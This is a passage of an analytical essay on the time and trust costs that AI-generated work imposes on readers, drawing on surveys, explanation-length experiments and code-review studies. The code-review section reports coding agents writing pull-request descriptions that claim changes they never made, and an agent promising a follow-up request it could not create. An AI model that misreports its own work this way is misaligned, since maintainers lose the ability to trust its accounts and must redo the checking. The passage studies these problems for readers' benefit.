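The number of readers needed for editing to save more time than it takes depends on how fast they read. Brysbaert puts most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute for non-fiction, so ten minutes of editing would save time overall with three readers at the slow end of that range, or five at the fast end. People reading in a second language are slower and gain more from the cut. Skimmers gain much less, because at the rate given earlier, 0.018 seconds per word, the 750 extra words take them only 13.5 seconds. Editing for them saves time overall only if there are at least 45 readers.

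The formula also gives everyone's minutes equal weight. If an hour of each reader's time costs the organisation three times as much as an hour of the sender's, editing saves money once the text has two readers.

In every row of the table, the sender loses ten minutes by editing. Only the readers save time, and they usually can't tell how long the text was before the sender cut it. A sender who cared only about their own time would never edit, however many people were on the mailing list.

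### Costs other than reading

Reading is often the smaller part of a recipient's work, which may also include checking claims, working out what the sender meant and writing a reply. Recipients may also miss the one line that mattered.

Checking time depends more on the number of claims than on the number of words. If the 750 surplus words contain five factual claims that each take two minutes to check, checking takes ten minutes, about three times as long as reading the words. Checking also has no obvious end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) that people generally know when something they are creating is good enough. Someone checking a text, she says, doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

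The recipient may be the first person to check an AI-written text. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though this figure doesn't show how often they do so.

A recipient can usually clear up an obscure passage by asking the sender, provided the sender understands it. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workers conducted for the software company Glean, describes a gradual loss of control. According to HR Dive, workers first stop fully understanding the output, then stop questioning it, and eventually stop feeling responsible for it. Asking a sender who doesn't understand a paragraph what it means is unlikely to help, so the recipient has to work it out from other sources.

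Longer messages can prompt longer replies. If a sender wants an opinion on one proposal and the model adds eight more, a conscientious colleague may comment on all nine.

Missing an important line is rarer than reading surplus words but can waste more of a reader's time. Suppose the news that a deadline has moved from Friday to Wednesday is in the sixth paragraph of the project update. If 5 per cent of readers miss it and each loses an hour as a result, the average loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per reader, almost as much as the time they spend reading the surplus words. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why putting the deadline first can matter more than removing another hundred words.

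Cutting too much can cancel the time saved, as with the engineer's note about login errors. With four readers, the group saves only 2.6 minutes, so one question about something the sender removed would cancel that if it took two minutes of each person's time.

### Length as a signal of effort

Before language models, writing a text nearly always took longer than reading it. Suppose someone drafts at 20 words a minute. A 900-word memo then takes 45 minutes to write and 3.8 minutes to read, so it takes twelve readers for their combined time to exceed the writer's. If a model writes the memo from a prompt that takes one minute to type, a single reader spends nearly four times as long on it as the sender did.

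The effort of writing used to limit how much people wrote, and it also helped readers decide what deserved their attention. Fahn and Li, in an article on AI and organisations, argue that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but informative signals of effort. A long, orderly report was hard to produce for someone who had not done the work. With a model, someone who hasn't done the work can now produce one almost as easily as someone who has. Readers therefore have to examine the substance of a text to find out whether it deserves their attention. Fahn and Li call this burden an evaluation tax.

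The law professor Matthew Sag writes in *The unwritten and the unread*, a September 2026 essay, that he read about 60 to 80 submissions in a year for two academic roundtables he helps run. Only one struck him as purely machine-made slop, but many others had what he took to be signs of AI drafting. He says competent prose now makes it harder to judge each paper's contribution, and to spot a weak paper or one whose author hadn't read the literature it claimed to add to.

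These are one reader's impressions, and Sag acknowledges that he doesn't know how any particular paper was written. But if he is right, most of the extra work comes from papers good enough to need a proper reading, because a reader can reject obvious nonsense after a page.

Sag also discusses an objection from John McGinnis, another law professor. McGinnis argues that unaided labour is only a means to better scholarship, and that making an article harder to produce doesn't improve it. In his view, AI can extend what a scholar can investigate, as a telescope extends what an astronomer can see. He still expects authors to verify their claims and stand behind their judgements. Sag finds this reasonable, but replies that it doesn't address the amount of text that human readers now face.

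The old signal had faults too. It favoured people with time to write and a good command of the language, and some of them used length to hide a lack of ideas. A model can help someone with a good idea and weak English get a fair reading, but it gives the same help to someone with no ideas to convey.

Sag sees the beginnings of a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's name for a market in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Buyers then offer less for every car, and owners of good cars stop selling. Something similar could happen to memos. Suppose a careful memo is worth 20 minutes of a reader's time, a careless one is worth nothing, and either takes 4 minutes to read. A reader who can't tell them apart should read them all if more than 1 in 5 (4 / 20) are careful. Below that share, the reader is better off ignoring them all, and careful writers lose much of their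 reason to take care.

Some readers already refuse to read whole categories of text. *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) discusses a variation on "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) that people use for text they won't read because they suspect a machine wrote it. Sag now has AI sort his personal email because so much of it consists of fluent, individually tailored requests for 20 minutes of his time.

Senders also respond to these suspicions. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI and workplace performance, a worker described removing filler from AI-written reports, replacing words they wouldn't normally use, and sometimes adding a grammatical mistake so that colleagues would know a human was involved. Removing the filler saves colleagues time, but adding a mistake only imitates the effort they are looking for.

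### The workslop survey

The best-known estimate of what poor AI-generated work costs recipients comes from BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In August and September 2025, they surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about workslop, which they define as AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to advance a task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* lists these estimates:

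- 40 per cent of desk workers had received workslop in the past month.
- 15.4 per cent of all the work that people received was workslop.
- Each case took 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with.
- The lost time cost $186 a month for each affected employee.

The researchers calculated the last figure from the time that respondents reported and their salaries. For an organisation with 10,000 employees, the annual cost is then

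$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 40% = $8.9 million

BetterUp rounds this to $9 million. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share of affected employees as 41 per cent, which would make the total $9.15 million and may explain why some accounts say "more than $9 million". ITPro also describes the $186 as a cost per employee, but the calculation applies it only to those who receive workslop. The average across the whole workforce is about $74 per employee per month.

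According to Fortune (2025), just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18 per cent of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16 per cent from managers. Seniority affects who fixes a poor draft. A manager can return it, but a project manager quoted in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck* (MacLellan, 2025) felt unable to confront a supervisor about one and did the supervisor's work instead.

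### How much of the two hours AI adds

Reading can't explain most of the reported time. In 1 hour and 56 minutes, someone reading at Brysbaert's average speed would get through about 27,600 words, while a 900-word memo takes less than four minutes. The rest must go mainly to the other tasks the researchers list, as quoted in Information Age, which include decoding the content, inferring missing context, redoing work and having uncomfortable exchanges with colleagues. The survey therefore doesn't measure the time lost to verbosity. Workslop is often too long, but a five-line summary with wrong figures can also be workslop.

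The times are also estimates from memory, and people probably remember the worst cases best. Respondents had to judge whether AI had produced the work. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that the researchers gave them a definition without using the word "workslop", which should have reduced the influence of a catchy label. But the definition is broad, and someone who receives a poor report can easily blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing. The team's later preprint, *Workslop* (2026), narrows the term to content that is predominantly AI-generated.

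Estimates of how many people send workslop are hard to reconcile. BetterUp says that 53 per cent of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time, while Axios reports that 18 per cent of people who use AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The gap may come from differences in wording or from how the researchers counted people who did it rarely.

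The estimate that these cases make up 15.4 per cent of the work people receive is also hard to reconcile with the time recipients lose. A later paper that cites the team's research puts that time at 3.4 hours a month, which is fewer than two cases at nearly two hours each. Together, the figures imply that a person receives only about 11 pieces of work a month, but most desk workers get more emails than that in a day. This is only a rough check, because respondents may have been thinking only of substantial documents and the figures may come from different versions of the data.

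BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary, it attributes workslop to poor leadership and employees' attitudes, says that a better AI tool won't solve the problem, and ends by advertising its own platform. The figures may still be right, and Stanford researchers took part in the survey, but BetterUp's interest is a reason to look closely at what the headline figure includes.

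Alex Liebscher, a senior research scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that recipients spend about 20 minutes more on a case of workslop than they would have if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, they would have spent around 1 hour and 36 minutes on the work anyway. Axios also notes that employees were producing bad memos and slides long before AI.

If AI adds only 20 of the 116 minutes, it accounts for about 17 per cent of the cost. The $186 a month becomes $32, and the $8.9 million a year becomes about $1.5 million. This assumes that people would have sent the same number of poor documents without AI. If easier drafting leads a colleague to send a report that they would never have written themselves, AI accounts for all 116 minutes. A full estimate would include these extra documents, but the figures here cover only the extra minutes per document.

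BetterUp describes its total as a minimum because it excludes damaged relationships and staff turnover. The total also excludes the time senders saved, so the net cost could be lower.

### Whether the sender saves more than recipients lose

If AI saves the sender g minutes and costs each of n recipients d extra minutes, the group's net saving is

g − n × d

If the sender saves 30 minutes and each recipient loses the 20 minutes that Liebscher estimates, the group saves 10 minutes overall when there is one recipient and loses 10 when there are two. Even with one, the recipient is worse off. If AI instead makes the text easier to use, everyone saves time.

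There is good evidence that AI saves senders time. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, cites experiments on professional writing, including Noy and Zhang (2023), in which people using AI finished faster and produced better work on average. Better work should often save the recipient time too, as when a colleague who writes confusing emails uses a model to put the request first. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to time both the sender and the people who act on the text.

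Surveys of AI users report large time savings, but they can't settle how the cost of a text divides between sender and recipients. In Glean's survey, 6,000 workers in the US, Britain and Australia said that AI saved them 11 hours a week, though they spent part of that time supervising it. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports on a survey of more than 1,100 US users by the automation company Zapier. These users spent an average of four and a half hours a week correcting or redoing AI output, yet 92 per cent said that AI made them more productive. Glean and Zapier both sell AI products to businesses. The reported hours are also those of the people using AI, and their corrections may have left recipients with less to correct.

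Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees about the receiving side. Their question was what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches the respondent, and about 990 people answered in their own words:

| What respondents described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Senders should read and verify the work before sharing it | 630 | 63.6% |
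| Senders should understand the work and be able to answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| The sender's saved effort becomes work for the recipient | 187 | 18.9% |
| AI can help a colleague communicate clearly or contribute more widely | 48 | 4.8% |

Several of the complaints are about effort more than errors. One respondent objected to spending longer understanding a text than its sender had spent creating it. Another had asked a colleague a question and received an AI answer that the respondent could have gotten without the colleague. The label "AI-generated, please verify" annoyed 14 people because it openly left the checking to them.

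The percentages reflect what came to mind when people thought about good and bad practice, not how often AI-written work makes recipients spend extra time. A question about practice probably attracts more complaints than praise, and all the respondents worked for one large technology company. Still, the 48 favourable answers include uses that could save time for both senders and recipients, such as summarising the main themes of long email threads and recorded calls.

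Senders can bear some of the burden of careless work if recipients notice it. In the BetterUp survey, 42 per cent of those who received workslop considered the sender less trustworthy afterwards, and 32 per cent did not want to work with that person again. A sender who expects this has a selfish reason to spend ten minutes editing. But Fahn and Li note that organisations tend to judge people by the documents and slides they produce, while careful checking is mostly invisible, so organisations may still reward people for sending more.

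The penalty can also fall on careful senders. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted 68 per cent of employees who had not used AI and 24 per cent of those who had. Under those conditions, a sender who admits using AI gains no trust by checking and shortening the draft.

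## What length does to a reader's understanding and judgement

Extra text could be worth the time it takes to read if it helped people understand an answer or notice that it was wrong. Most experiments on this question compare answers with and without an explanation. Only a few compare longer explanations with shorter ones, and they provide little evidence that more words improve people's judgement.

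### Longer explanations and confidence

The best evidence on length comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In one of their experiments, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers varied how sure the model sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how much it explained:

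- Long explanations, written without any limit, had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.
- Short explanations, for which the model had to use as few words as possible, had a median of 24 to 34 words.
- The briefest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words.

Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so one length couldn't look worse than another because it came with harder questions.

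People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, were 25 for the first difference and over 100 for the second. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the results were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not.

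The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. The gap is probably noise, since the Bayes factor was about four to one in favour of no difference. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 75 to 78 per cent on the same measure.

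Participants rarely knew enough to check what they read. On the multiple-choice questions they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When the two answers differed, the participant was right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Experts might benefit more from an extra 80 words.

The long explanations also differed from the short ones in content, because the model wrote each version separately. In one example, the question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. In the long, unsure explanation, the model first doubted that the carts would move in the same direction and then concluded that they would have the same velocity, while in the short one it only expressed doubt.

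How sure the model sounded helped readers more than the length of its explanation did, provided the wording was accurate. A model can state its confidence in nine words. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations.

### An apparent advantage for medium length

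In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Natalie Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were right and seven contained planted errors. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

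| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| The answer was right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

People seem to have caught errors about twice as often in medium-length answers. But the intervals are wide, and those for medium and long answers overlap considerably. Even the best figure for wrong answers is close to chance.

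A more serious problem is that Friedman and colleagues didn't vary the length of the same answer. They had only seven wrong answers across three length groups, or just over two per group on average. If one medium-length answer contained an obvious error, that alone could produce the advantage for medium-length answers. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, but it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of two or three particular questions.

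The errors were also unusual, because the researchers changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact. Participants could catch an error by noticing that the last line contradicted the rest, and some did notice a switch at the end. The result might be different for a mistake in the middle of an otherwise consistent argument.

### Signs of difficulty in real conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that paid volunteers in the US had with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. Nobody asked these users whether they understood the replies, so the researchers looked for two signs of difficulty: prompts that largely repeated an earlier one, and messages that asked for clarification because the reply was confusing, such as "I don't get your answer".

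Longer replies were associated with fewer repeated prompts in both finance and health. In each domain, every extra word in the average reply multiplied the odds of a repeated prompt by 0.997, so the odds were 26 per cent lower with 100 extra words (0.997^100 = 0.74). In finance, length had no significant overall association with requests for clarification.

The association with length also changed with the kind of text:

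- **Vocabulary.** In short replies, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts. This advantage shrank as replies grew longer, and in finance it disappeared at about 600 words. The same interaction appeared in health.
- **Density.** Wang and colleagues measured density as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. In finance, longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification when density was low and with more when it was high. Health conversations showed no significant interaction of this kind.

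Difficulty also varied with the task. In finance, the odds of a request for clarification were 2.6 times as high when the user was trying to learn about a subject and a quarter lower when the user wanted a simple fact. The researchers adjusted for the task but didn't test whether length matters more for some tasks than for others.

None of this shows that lengthening a reply would make it easier to understand. Reply length depends partly on the request, and some requests are more likely to need a second attempt regardless of the reply. A user who gives up on an 800-word reply and closes the window doesn't repeat the prompt, so the conversation shows no sign of difficulty. Someone who repeats a prompt may have understood the reply and wanted another version.

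The way the researchers measured length could also create part of the association. They averaged every reply in a conversation unless the user repeated a prompt, in which case they averaged only the replies before the repetition. If replies tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, conversations without repetition would have longer average replies for that reason alone.

Wang and colleagues found that the odds of a repeated prompt were about four times as high in Gemini conversations as in those with the other assistant, even after adjusting for the user's aim, the topic and the measured features of the text. This suggests that these measures leave out a lot. The two products may differ in how well their replies are organised, or they may attract different users with different questions, but the data can't show which.

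In the AI tutor study described earlier, which was also observational, students were by contrast less likely to show understanding after longer replies. The studies measured different things, and both associations could arise without length having any effect on the reader.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load theory suggests why length alone predicts so little about how hard a text is to understand. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. According to the theory, the strain on it depends mainly on how many items a reader has to consider together. A list of 23 weeks is long but easy because each line makes sense without the others. A 40-word contract clause can be difficult if it has three exceptions that modify one another.

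Cognitive load theory separates the difficulty of the material from the difficulty added by poor presentation, such as the stacked nouns and odd wording common in recent machine prose. Explanations that help a beginner can also hinder an expert, which psychologists call the expertise-reversal effect.

Wang and colleagues use these ideas to interpret their results. They suggest that readers can handle only so much complexity in a reply, so they can cope with varied vocabulary or dense text in a short reply but not in a long one. This explanation fits some of the findings, but the study didn't measure cognitive load.

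*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that presentation matters. In the study, 125 people looked for the faulty step in a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions appeared in four layouts with the same reasoning. People caught 73.5 per cent of errors in plain text and 85.6 per cent in an interactive diagram of the steps, and the diagram cut the time per problem from 64.7 seconds to 57.9. The two other interactive layouts also beat plain text. All three interactive layouts had slightly more to read, because they added a short summary of the problem's key numbers, but people still worked faster.

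This was a favourable setting for catching errors, because 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained one. Someone reading a colleague's report wouldn't expect errors that often.

Structure also saved time in *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations of an AI's recommendations on very small screens. People took longer to choose with any kind of explanation than with none, but unstructured text slowed them more than twice as much as structured text. Both formats improved their understanding of the reasons behind the recommendation by nearly the same amount.

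Text that is easy to process can make people less careful. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly taken from science articles. About 30 per cent of these facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written justification of the answer. Workload was scored from 0 to 20.

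| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Workload | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 11.6 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 9.7 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI justification | 25.4 seconds | 9.5 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the groups' overall accuracy and acceptance rates. People found the two shorter aids about equally easy to use, but those given the justification missed more than half of the errors. The paragraphs gave readers evidence to compare with the answer, while the justification was mostly an argument that the answer was right.

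When the answer drew on several parts of the article, as a summary of its main finding does, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the justification. They also did somewhat better than those with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, each with an AI's response. Some responses were a single sentence and others added a paragraph of explanation. The explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. It also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer, from 71 per cent when the response had no explanation or sources to 28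 per cent.

Links to sources worked better than explanations at limiting misplaced trust. When answers came with links and no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78 to 68 per cent, and agreement with right answers rose from 67 to 73 per cent. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which can't be taken for granted with an AI's sources.

Some wrong explanations accidentally helped readers by contradicting themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI wrongly said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could work out from those figures that the true share is about half, whereas a bare "yes" would have given them nothing to check. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was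 consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found a similar problem with one-sided explanations of answers to hard science questions. People who read explanations arguing both for and against the AI's answer accepted 68 per cent of right answers and 47 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 60 and 54 per cent for people who saw only the answer. With 25 people in each group, the seven-point difference for wrong answers could easily be chance.

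The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60 per cent of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent, which is higher than the AI's own score.

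| Experiment | Right AI answers accepted, without and with an explanation | AI errors caught, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67% → 78% | 22% → 17% |
| Palod and colleagues, science questions, one-sided explanation | 60% → 74% | 46% → 42% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

The LSAT students did better in both columns, even though catching an error required them to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. This is probably partly because the model had to comment on every answer option in one or two sentences, so students could compare the options instead of reading a case for just one. Unlike a question about Brazil's population, an LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so students can check an explanation against the text.

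The improvement probably didn't come from the number of words. Another group saw explanations by human experts, also at most about two sentences each, and got only 55.5 per cent of the questions right. Each group had 20 students, but the difference in scores between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant.

The benefit didn't carry over to visual puzzles. In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer to a puzzle and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after the answer and stayed level at 49 per cent after the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. Half of the explanations were in words, and half were images showing which parts of the puzzle had influenced the AI. The AI models were also different for the puzzles and the LSAT questions, so the kind of task may not fully explain the difference.

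*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of explanation changed how often people followed an AI's predictions but had no significant effect on how often their decisions were right.

### Length apart from explanation

Adding an explanation to an answer makes the text longer but also gives the reader reasons, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of length. To do that, researchers would have to give people the same claims and reasons in different numbers of words. Friedman and colleagues recommend roughly this experiment, with versions of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

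Until someone runs a direct test, the closest evidence is Steyvers and colleagues' comparison of long and short explanations for the same questions. Palod and colleagues made a weaker comparison, between a model's full reasoning and a summary of it. People who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who read the summary (75 per cent against 66) and slightly more wrong ones (54 per cent against 51), but the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

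A longer explanation therefore probably makes people more likely to believe an answer, whether or not it is right. No good evidence shows that length itself helps them judge answers better, and none of these experiments establishes an ideal number of words. An extra sentence can still be worth reading if it gives the reader something to check, as the population figures did.

The experiments that compared explanations of different lengths, or added an explanation to a bare answer, mostly used texts of under 200 words, and participants were paid to judge them. A colleague with other work to do may skim a 900-word memo or stop halfway, and so miss an error because they never read that part. These experiments could hardly detect errors missed in this way.

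## The load on people who review code

Code review leaves an unusually full record of the burden machine-written work puts on its recipients, because much of this review happens in public on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by opening a pull request, which contains the changed code and a written description. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews the request and decides whether to merge it. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, can now write the code and the description in minutes.

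Suppose a user of a free calendar program asks an agent to fix a bug that shows some meetings an hour late. The agent changes 37 lines in two files, writes a description of 100 words and opens a pull request. If the user does nothing more, these tasks pass to the maintainer:

| Step | What the maintainer has to do | What the sender could have done first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the description | Work out which bug it refers to and why this fix is the right one | Link to the bug report and give the reason for the fix |
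| Comparing it with the code | Discover that the description mentions three new tests and the code contains one | Read the change and correct the description |
| Testing | Try the fix with calendars from several countries | Do the same and report the results |
| Asking questions | Ask why the fix skips all-day events, and read the replies | Understand the change well enough to answer |
| Owning the code | Repair it next year if it breaks | Agree to look after it |

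### Descriptions and comments

There is little direct evidence on whether AI-written descriptions are too long. *PR4Code* (2026) gives median lengths of 577 characters for Java projects and 669 for Python projects, which is roughly 100 words, or less than half a minute of reading. The longest descriptions exceed 30,000 characters and would take about 19 minutes to read. These figures don't separate people's descriptions from agents'.

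*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five agents but includes no human-written descriptions. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot wrote the most text. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, and its pull requests reached a decision fastest, in a median of 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so this speed is poor evidence that lists help reviewers.

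Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a program to predict which pull requests from AI agents would attract the most reviews and comments. The length of the description was one of the three strongest predictors, along with the number of lines added and the total number of lines changed. But larger changes usually need longer descriptions, so the extra words may not have caused the extra work.

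Reviewers complain at least as much about descriptions that tell them too little. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written requests. The most common reason for postponing or skipping such a request, selected by 64.9 per cent, was a vague or generic AI-generated description. In the open answers about communication, 22 per cent of the usable responses described generated requests as broad, verbose, noisy, low-effort or otherwise burdensome to review, so that figure does not measure complaints about length alone.

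AI tools also review code, and their comments seem to be harder to read than people's. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, scored review comments in 300 open-source projects with a standard readability formula, where higher scores mean easier text. People's comments averaged 67 to 73 and AI tools' comments 43 to 44. Such formulas are based on word and sentence length, so they are a rough guide to technical text. Developers adopted 56.5 per cent of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6 per cent of those from AI tools. Someone who reads every suggestion therefore reads about six from an AI tool for each one they adopt, and fewer than two from a person.

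### Comparing the description with the code

A description saves the maintainer time only if it matches the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 agent requests with a formula that looks for mismatches, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed. It flagged 406 requests, or 1.7 per cent. When the researchers classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand, they found that:

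- 45.4 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made;
- 22.0 per cent understated how much had changed;
- 18.8 per cent were placeholders or generic text.

Many of these descriptions were too short. A maintainer who reads "minor cleanup" above a change to twelve files has to read the code to find out what changed.

The 1.7 per cent is a rough estimate. On 600 requests that people had labelled, about a quarter of the formula's warnings were false alarms, and it missed 45 per cent of the misleading descriptions. The formula also compares the length of the description with the size of the change, so it can penalise a description for being concise. GitHub Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 flagged requests. Some of those may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

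Maintainers merged 28.3 per cent of the flagged requests and 80.0 per cent of the others. The flagged requests they merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but most of that time probably passed with nobody working on the request.

Most agent descriptions seem reasonably faithful. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) measured how closely descriptions matched the developers' or agents' notes on the individual steps of a change, and found average similarities of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. But maintainers can't tell in advance which descriptions are misleading, so they have reason to check them all even if only a small share are.

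### Testing a change that looks finished

Projects usually run automated tests on every pull request, but passing them doesn't show that the code solves the right problem. In the calendar example, the tests might cover only one country's clock changes. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered a question about this, 56 per cent said they now spent more effort checking that pull requests addressed the right problem, and 15 per cent disagreed.

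Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For code reorganised with no intended change in behaviour, 52 per cent were likely to accept a person's version and 20 per cent an AI-written one. For documentation, the figures were 85 and 67 per cent. Reviewers therefore care whether a person or an AI wrote the code, although few reject AI-written code outright. The questions probably exaggerate the difference, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

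Reviewers in the same survey said what they require before they start on an AI-written request. The most common requirement was passing tests (66.5 per cent), followed by a clear description or intent (56.9 per cent) and evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8 per cent). Only 19.2 per cent said they applied the same criteria to all requests. Rahman and colleagues define reviewability as the degree to which a request gives reviewers enough context, evidence and human accountability to use their time well, so correct code can still be hard to review if nobody explains why it is correct.

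A supervised agent need not create much extra work for reviewers. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of the agent requests and 91.0 per cent of the others. Among merged requests, 54.9 per cent of the agent requests and 58.5 per cent of the others needed no revision, and the amount of revision in the rest did not differ significantly. More of the agent requests combined several purposes (39.9 against 12.2 per cent), but the second purpose was often to add tests, which can help a reviewer.

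### Questions and ownership

Zhong and colleagues also counted the comments in conversations about particular blocks of code. Conversations that a human reviewer started averaged 1.76 comments when a person had written the code and about 1.97 when an agent had, an increase of 11.8 per cent. The count includes the agent's own replies, so the reviewer may have had more to read without writing any more. The comparison doesn't adjust for how difficult the changes were.

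Some conversations can be very tiring even when the average is small. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate request. The agent said it would, but when the reviewer asked where the new request was, it replied that it couldn't create one. The reviewer eventually complained that it should have said so before offering. A human sender who understood the agent's limits could have prevented this exchange.

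*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests gave the agent instructions rather than judging the code. A maintainer who writes these comments is doing the job of the person who started the agent.

Someone has to fix merged code when it fails. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports that, among functions and other named pieces of code that were later removed, those added by agents had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. That could mean more repair work for maintainers, or only that people who use agents revise their work quickly. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that a pull request leaves unresolved. They derived the idea from survey answers and didn't measure it in hours.

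### Number, length and two kinds of request

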